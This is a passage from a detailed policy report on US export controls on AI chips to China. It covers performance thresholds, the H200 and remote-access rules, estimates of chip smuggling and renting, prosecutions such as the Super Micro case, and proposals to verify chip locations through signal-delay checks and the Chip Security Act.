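This authority works only to the extent that companies and governments cooperate. TSMC complies because it needs American machines and because Taiwan's government broadly agrees with the policy. Huawei kept making its Ascend chips after BIS warned companies in May 2025 that using them risked breaking US export law, since Huawei had probably relied on US technology to make them.

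### How the rules measure a chip

The limits depend mainly on two numbers. Total processing performance, or TPP, measures how fast a chip calculates:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits, or binary digits, it uses for each number. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of them.

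The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Without a limit on density, a designer could split one fast chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and the buyer could connect them. A 300-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,300 would have a density of 7.7, which is high enough to need a licence even though its TPP is below the limit.

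The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the current versions of both measures. The stricter category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fall outside both categories.

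| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 2,370 |
| Processor area (square millimetres) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |

The H20's TPP is just over 1 per cent below the limit of 2,400. The chip computes at about a seventh of the H100's speed but has faster memory, which neither TPP nor performance density measures. The 2023 limits therefore restricted training much more than inference, which depends more on memory speed.

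### Four years of changing limits

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 still had about the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the test of link speed and added one of performance density, which ended sales of the H800. It also required licences for exports to several dozen more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operated.

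In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with broad exceptions for about 18 close partners. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

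Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, it was unclear which parts of the older rules still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten some of them. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). The delay let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's Reuters report, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

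Policy on direct sales to China changed direction even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

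### The H200 rule of January 2026

The rule implementing this announcement took effect in January 2026. For buyers in China, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with about the same TPP as the H100 and a memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do not. The added limit on memory speed suggests that officials had learned from the H20.

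Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), China and Macau together may receive no more than half as many units of a product as US customers have. The exporter must certify that US buyers have enough supply and that making chips for China will not take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers so that it does not rent the chips to anyone US rules bar from having them. The administration also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing.

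Two of these conditions protect American customers from shortages and do nothing to prevent misuse. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the licence allows, but it cannot predict what the buyer will do with the chip. Only the customer screening and the existing bans on military users address how people use the chips, and once the chips are in China, the screening depends on the buyer's honesty.

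### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A company that wanted faster chips than the licences allowed could rent them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese developer that could not import Blackwell chips could therefore use thousands of them in Malaysia.

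The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close that gap. Under the rule, anyone exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule does not redefine renting as an export. The companies covered are those that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran, North Korea and Sudan (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The bureau will review applications case by case.

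"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. For newer chips, it is about 330 B200s or a little over four of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. A site with 760 H100s draws around one megawatt, so the threshold is very low for an industry that builds data centres a hundred times that size. It is close to the 720 H100s that, by the earlier estimate, would be enough for an AI to read everything people in Mali write and say.

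An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "linked" data centres count as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to Chinese companies would together provide about 14 million TPP and need a licence. However, a Chinese developer might be able to rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. This would be awkward for training a single large model but would work well for running a finished one, since each site could answer requests on its own.

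The rule also applies when an operator later changes how it uses its chips. If a Thai operator buys chips to serve local banks and later rents computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips from someone else. Operators that were already providing this much computing power to such companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off the chips an operator already has, but operators that want to buy more in future have a reason to comply.

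The rule's other main licence requirement covers advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, in which a controlled chip reaches a buyer or country not allowed to have it. Investigators suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. So Microsoft can keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exemption is convenient for American cloud companies, but BIS can also inspect and fine them far more easily.

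BIS can add countries to the five. It says it will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports from those countries or tightening controls on exports to them.

### Exemptions, and what the rule repealed

The data-centre requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can run a recommender system at one time and train a language model at another. An operator could check by inspecting what its customer's software does, but a customer with something to hide has reason to object.

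The rule also tightens a check on chip factories. TSMC and its competitors must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this for designers in countries that need licences. The purpose is to stop companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips from having equivalent ones made abroad. This is a real concern because Huawei has already used a processor made by TSMC.

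Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. This changes little, because the government never enforced that control. But the United States is left with no general licence requirement for exporting a frontier model, even though it requires one for the chips that train it and the model is far easier to move. A company that sends closed weights to a foreign data centre must still obey sanctions and the bans on certain military users. A broader control would have been hard to enforce, and most developers already guard their weights for commercial reasons.

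The table shows the main requirements for chips in the stricter category as of early December 2026.

| Recipient | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Most buyers in close US allies, such as Germany or Japan | No licence |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the company is American and the required reports are filed |
| Buyers in China, for the H200 and slower chips | Licence, case-by-case review with conditions |
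| Buyers in China, for faster chips | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | Licence, wherever they are |
| Foreign data centres that provide over 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China and other embargoed countries | Licence, case-by-case review |
| Data centres in the United States that rent to Chinese companies | No export licence |

The last row shows a large gap in the export controls. A Chinese company can still rent Nvidia chips in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is not an export. Rogelberg (2026) points out in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Biden administration also allowed this. Allowing it contradicts the controls less than it seems to, because American police and courts have authority over a data centre in Texas, and its owner can close the customer's account.

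That reasoning also supports an objection to the whole rule. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad can lose access to them at any time, whereas one that buys H200s keeps them. On this view, Washington has restricted the safer arrangement and licensed the riskier one. The objection is weaker because foreign operators are not keen to monitor their best customers, and because renting gave Chinese developers Blackwell chips that they could not have got a licence to import.

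### Has anything changed since the rule took effect?

Nvidia has stopped using its permission to sell to China. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips but was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China, and so no further licensed sales of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200 (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The licensed sales had been a substantial source of computing power for China. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, more than 100 times the threshold in the remote-access rule.

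The January rule did not require Nvidia to stop selling AI chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market. Sales could resume, since a company's forecast is a prudent assumption for investors and not a promise.

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect, but they did not resolve their dispute over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two presidents expect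 to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

The rule may not survive unchanged. It took effect before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January. In announcing it, the Commerce Department said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Trump said some of his officials want to be friendly with China and others want "a blowup", and he called both views acceptable. He is relaxed enough about the outcome that a trade deal could easily loosen the rule. Still, the rule already seems to be affecting business. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, though some of that might have happened anyway.

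### Whom do the rules aim at?

The November rule lists the harms BIS fears from advanced models: weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. These overlap a good deal with the misuses AI companies have documented. The rule's licence requirements depend on where a company has its headquarters, where the chips are going and how much computing power is involved, not on whether anyone has been caught doing any of these things.

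Basing the rules on where a customer's parent company is headquartered makes them workable, because a seller can look that up but cannot know what the customer intends. It also makes them crude. A Chinese hospital that wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Thailand to study scans faces the same requirement as a contractor for the People's Liberation Army, and the reviewing official has to tell them apart. The limit on renting does not apply to companies from the United Arab Emirates, because the country is not under a US arms embargo, even though Anthropic linked Emirati officials to a large influence operation.

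The export rules are mostly not designed to stop criminals and terrorists. US sanctions forbid sales to listed people and groups, but this works only against those the government has already identified. A gang that rents eight H100s from a German cloud company needs no licence, and neither does the cloud company. The activist who broke into at least 14 organisations in 2026 used stolen access to Claude, so did not need to buy or rent a chip.

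## How many restricted chips are smuggled or rented?

Chinese companies have gained access to restricted American chips by smuggling them into China, buying them through foreign subsidiaries, or renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Smuggling has been illegal since the first controls of October 2022. Foreign subsidiaries have needed a licence since November 2023, although for about a year it was unclear whether that requirement still applied. Renting was generally legal until the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

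The best available estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, but the true amount smuggled could be less than half the estimate or more than double it. The figures for the other two routes are much less reliable.

### Counting smuggled chips

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) gives a higher median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS repeatedly simulated two smuggling routes: shell companies buying small lots from resellers, and cloud companies acting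 as fronts that buy in bulk and pass on a portion. It took the number of fronts and the size of their orders from news reports where it could and guessed the rest. As a rough check, it found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts from public allegations about chips that left the legal supply chain in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this total for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scales it up because investigators miss a lot of smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each sells in a year and adds something for buyers who bypass dealers, which gives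 about 700,000. The inputs are uncertain; for 2025, Epoch allows for 20 to 200 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Combining the two calculations gives 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The weakest input is the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers values from 10 to 80 per cent. If 130,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged chips reached China, the total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.3 million at 10 per cent and about 160,000 at 80 per cent. The estimate also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged chips.

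The table gives three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. Aqib Zakaria is an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| Zakaria | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

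The three estimates are not fully independent, since Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per chip in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference equals about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but those reasons can hardly explain a gap this wide in this product.

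The trade that can be documented shipment by shipment is far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS regards these as a small visible part of the trade, which is probably right, but any larger figure rests on allegations or modelling.

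CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives a much larger figure, which is probably a mistake. It reports that more than a million deliberately slowed Nvidia chips have reached China through "gray markets", citing only unnamed analysts. The figure most likely comes from legal sales. An article from Epoch AI put Nvidia's legal deliveries to China in 2024 at roughly a million chips, mostly slowed H800s and H20s. Hardly anyone needed to smuggle chips they could buy legally, so the million should not be added to the smuggling estimates.

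### What share of China's computing power is that?

Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal import or domestic production by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would make up about 35 per cent of the computing power inside the country, or 20 to 57 per cent across Epoch's range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which includes Western computing power that Chinese companies rent. Smuggled chips would make up about a quarter of that total.

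These shares are based on arithmetic speed, so they reflect training capacity better than inference capacity. For example, the H20s that China bought legally count as only about 220,000 H100s, which understates their value for inference. For the chips China acquired in 2024, CNAS estimated separate shares for training and inference capacity, with medians of 10 and 6 per cent and ranges reaching 40 and 30 per cent.

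Epoch estimates that smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. It rose partly because the United States stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in the following three months, many of them B200s, which are much faster than the H20.

### Charges, pleas and denials

The largest American prosecution involves Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

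Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said that the alleged conduct broke its own rules and that it was cooperating with the investigation, Converge Digest reported. The $2.5 billion is the value of what the defendants allegedly sold to an intermediary. Epoch notes that the indictment explicitly puts only $510 million of it in China, although it also says that most of the servers went there.

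The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a second, much smaller case from March 2026, an alleged attempt to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says that its checks worked and that the accused never received any chips from it. Authorities in Singapore have arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. Proven quantities are modest by comparison. One of the larger ones is the 1,776 H100s covered by a plea deal in the case of a firm called Hao Global. Those chips are believed to have reached China.

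Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to assess because much of its business was legal. It built data centres across Southeast Asia and sold their computing power to Chinese technology giants, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth $4.6 billion, and that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or somewhere Nvidia had not looked. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled.

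In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company with Singaporean police, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The departments say that Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), reported that the Commerce inquiry halted suddenly after Nvidia intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. Both accounts could be partly true. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress are looking into whether Nvidia's contacts with officials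 affected the inquiry.

Megaspeed said in November that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. On 8 December prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

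### Chips bought or rented abroad

The evidence on chips going to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries comes from one anonymous source. When the US government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some sellers apparently concluded that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary no longer needed a licence. The source, who is in the chip supply chain, told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through this gap before BIS guidance closed it a year later (Tolomia 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). BIS maintains that the licence requirement had applied all along. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter. Other sellers may not have received such a letter. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

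Rented chips stay outside China, but models built on them can be brought into the country. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take them home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

No reliable total exists for how much computing power Chinese developers rented in Southeast Asia before November 2026, but Megaspeed's catalogued chips give some sense of the scale. If they were the same mix of models as the missing chips, 86,000 of them would equal about 190,000 H100s, more than a quarter of Epoch's estimate for all smuggling. Megaspeed is one operator, and some of its capacity may have served customers from other countries.

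*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for how much China rents through cloud computing worldwide. The upper figure, which reflects how much capacity American cloud companies might have to spare, is implausible because it is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China uses, rented or not. But even the lower figure is as large as Epoch's estimate of smuggling, so before the November rule, Chinese companies may have gained as much computing power by renting chips legally as by smuggling them. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how much computing power China uses unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

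### A small agency and a large trade

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 to run all US export controls, not just those on AI chips. The White House asked Congress to raise it to $313 million for 2026. CNAS compares the agency's enforcement budget, about $55 million a year, with the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably made from three reported cases. The enforcement budget had been shrinking in real terms, even after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the agency many new controls to enforce.

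Inspections abroad are slow and depend on the host government. Agents needed the help of Singaporean police to visit Megaspeed, and one visit may reveal little. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that Sun helped deceive a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends certifying chip distributors, allowing only approved shipping firms to carry the chips, and posting more investigators in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. Another proposal is to make the chips report their location.

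Other governments have begun to help. Malaysia introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars at Kuala Lumpur airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure in October. Together the two seizures were worth about US$25 million, less than 1 per cent of the gap in the trade statistics.

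Punishment is getting tougher. The Departments of Commerce and Justice say that 17 people have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that fines across all export-control cases are 18 times what they were under Biden. A few very large fines could account for most of that increase, and fines for other goods don't show how well BIS polices AI chips. The bigger problem is delay. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, but they did not bring charges until March 2026. Smuggled chips can be used for years in that time, and convicting the smugglers does not recover them.

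### What the leaks mean for misuse

Controls that leak this much work more like a tax than a ban for a government with money. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At the prices in the Super Micro case, 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about $12 billion from the manufacturer, so Chinese buyers may have paid an extra $6 billion to $12 billion. China's government and largest companies can afford that. The developers who use the chips may not always bear the extra cost. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

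The controls probably do more to prevent very large concentrations of chips. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. Orders of these sizes are useful for running finished models, but putting 100,000 chips in one building would take dozens or hundreds of them. This argument will be weaker if prosecutors prove their allegation that thousands of Super Micro servers went to China.

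Closing one route can also push buyers towards another. Smuggling rose when the United States stopped H20 sales, and it could rise again now that Chinese companies must rent from licensed cloud providers. Providers can cut customers off, so a switch from renting to smuggling would give the United States less control over each chip, even if China ended up with fewer chips.

With this much leakage, chip controls offer almost no protection against small users. A thousandth of the chips in Epoch's estimate would be 660 H100s, which is nearly enough to monitor everyone in Mali, and some biological design models can be trained on only a few dozen. To keep chips from the smallest users, BIS would have to stop nearly every smuggled chip, and even then those users could legally rent a few.

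## Can chips be located and their use monitored?

A government that wants to monitor AI chips may need to know where a chip is, who is using it, how much computation a job takes and what the job is. These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to find out. Existing methods can locate most chips if their owners cooperate, but those methods reveal much less about what the chips are computing, and very little when an owner wants to hide it.

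| Question | In use | Partly developed or tested | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Inspections, voluntary monitoring software | Checks by signal delay | Compulsory checks on exported AI chips |
| Who is using it? | Cloud companies' customer records, screening under export rules | Nothing beyond single companies | A general duty to check customers, with records shared between companies |
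| How much computation does the job take? | Billing records, electricity meters, developers' own figures | Counters that chips already contain for debugging | Meters on the chip that its owner cannot alter |
| What is the job? | Logs kept by companies that host models | Software that recognises training runs | Limits on the links between chips, secure processors that check declared jobs |

### Timing a chip's reply

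Shao (2026), in *Chip Wall*, describes three ways to locate a device. In asset-reported methods, the device reports its own position, as a phone does with GPS. Topology-based methods infer the position from the device's network address and the route its traffic takes, and delay-based methods time the device's replies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that owners can easily fake the results of the first two. Delay is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light.

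Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. In a delay check, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware, and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

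A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km from the server. China's southernmost province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. Indirect cables, network switches and signing the message all add delay. An owner can add more to make a chip look further away than it is, but cannot make it look closer. The monitor therefore requires proof that each chip is near where it should be, and doesn't have to find smuggled chips in China.

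This is harder close to a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a Hanoi server within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a Chinese location. Ordinary network equipment could use up much of that time, so the monitor might need a landmark inside the data centre.

The main weakness is the private key, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection first. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the key as impossible to extract, but GeoComply sells location checks. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for each chip, unless a single flaw exposed all the keys.

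The monitor also has to work out why a chip has not responded. It may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or on a network that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. Suppose that 3 million chips are abroad and 1 per cent of them, or 30,000, are not responding for innocent reasons. If smugglers have taken another 100,000, about three-quarters of the unresponsive chips are smuggled, but if they have taken 3,000, only one in eleven is. Smugglers often move whole orders, though, and a thousand chips that stopped responding at the same time would stand out.

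### CSET's qualified recommendation

The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It compares delay checks with other ways of geolocating chips, inventory software, physical inspections, video inspections and inspections of chips that owners send in by post, judging each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

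CSET favours a central system of delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Delay checks are more cost-effective than inspections, and the advantage grows as companies install more chips, because an inspector has to travel to every site while a server can check another chip for very little. CSET expects the system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But CSET warns that the system has significant shortcomings that limit its net value and have received too little attention.

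A lead is only useful if somebody acts on it. Delay checks might have shown within days how many of the uncatalogued chips in the Megaspeed case were still in Southeast Asia, but officials had been investigating the company since 2024, so a lack of leads was not the only problem. Delay checks look more promising in the Super Micro case, in which one of the accused allegedly helped deceive an inspector. Chips in storage can't reply to a delay check, but an inspector who could have the servers switched on and check each chip's signature would be much harder to fool.

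CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, so that industry can test several. BIS could later require the best one or keep the flexible approach. A single body should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest such as Nvidia having to report on its own customers.

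### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. As first introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days, according to congress.wiki. Later versions are looser, including one that Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered in June 2026 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

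Huizenga's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to China or another destination of concern. The mechanism could be a delay check, a periodic audit of the site, or a statement from an American company that it controls its chips and can account for all of them. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Microsoft might only have to provide such a statement for its chips in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor's chips might have to respond to a landmark server.

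The requirement would apply to data-centre chips when somebody exports them or transfers them abroad, so it would not help find chips that smugglers have already taken to China. Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip's location and user, but would not have to. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, it could also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

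*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, makes two objections to the version that a House committee passed in March. The first is that "periodic" inspections give owners time to hide things. Commerce could fix this in its regulations, since nothing in the text forbids surprise visits. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the deadlines are too long. If the act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement might not apply until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. By then, developers will probably have stopped using many of today's chips to train frontier models.

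The text also became weaker between March and June. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce to make companies report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June version, Commerce "may" require these reports. Without them, BIS might never learn about many of the chips that do not respond.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the MIT Technology Review interview in which he said this. Foster has nothing in writing,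 and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia's own software gives Foster's account some support. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Such a tool is easier to build when owners want to find their chips than when they want to hide something, so the association's objection that the technology is untested has some merit. But the bill accepts a site audit, so it still seems feasible.

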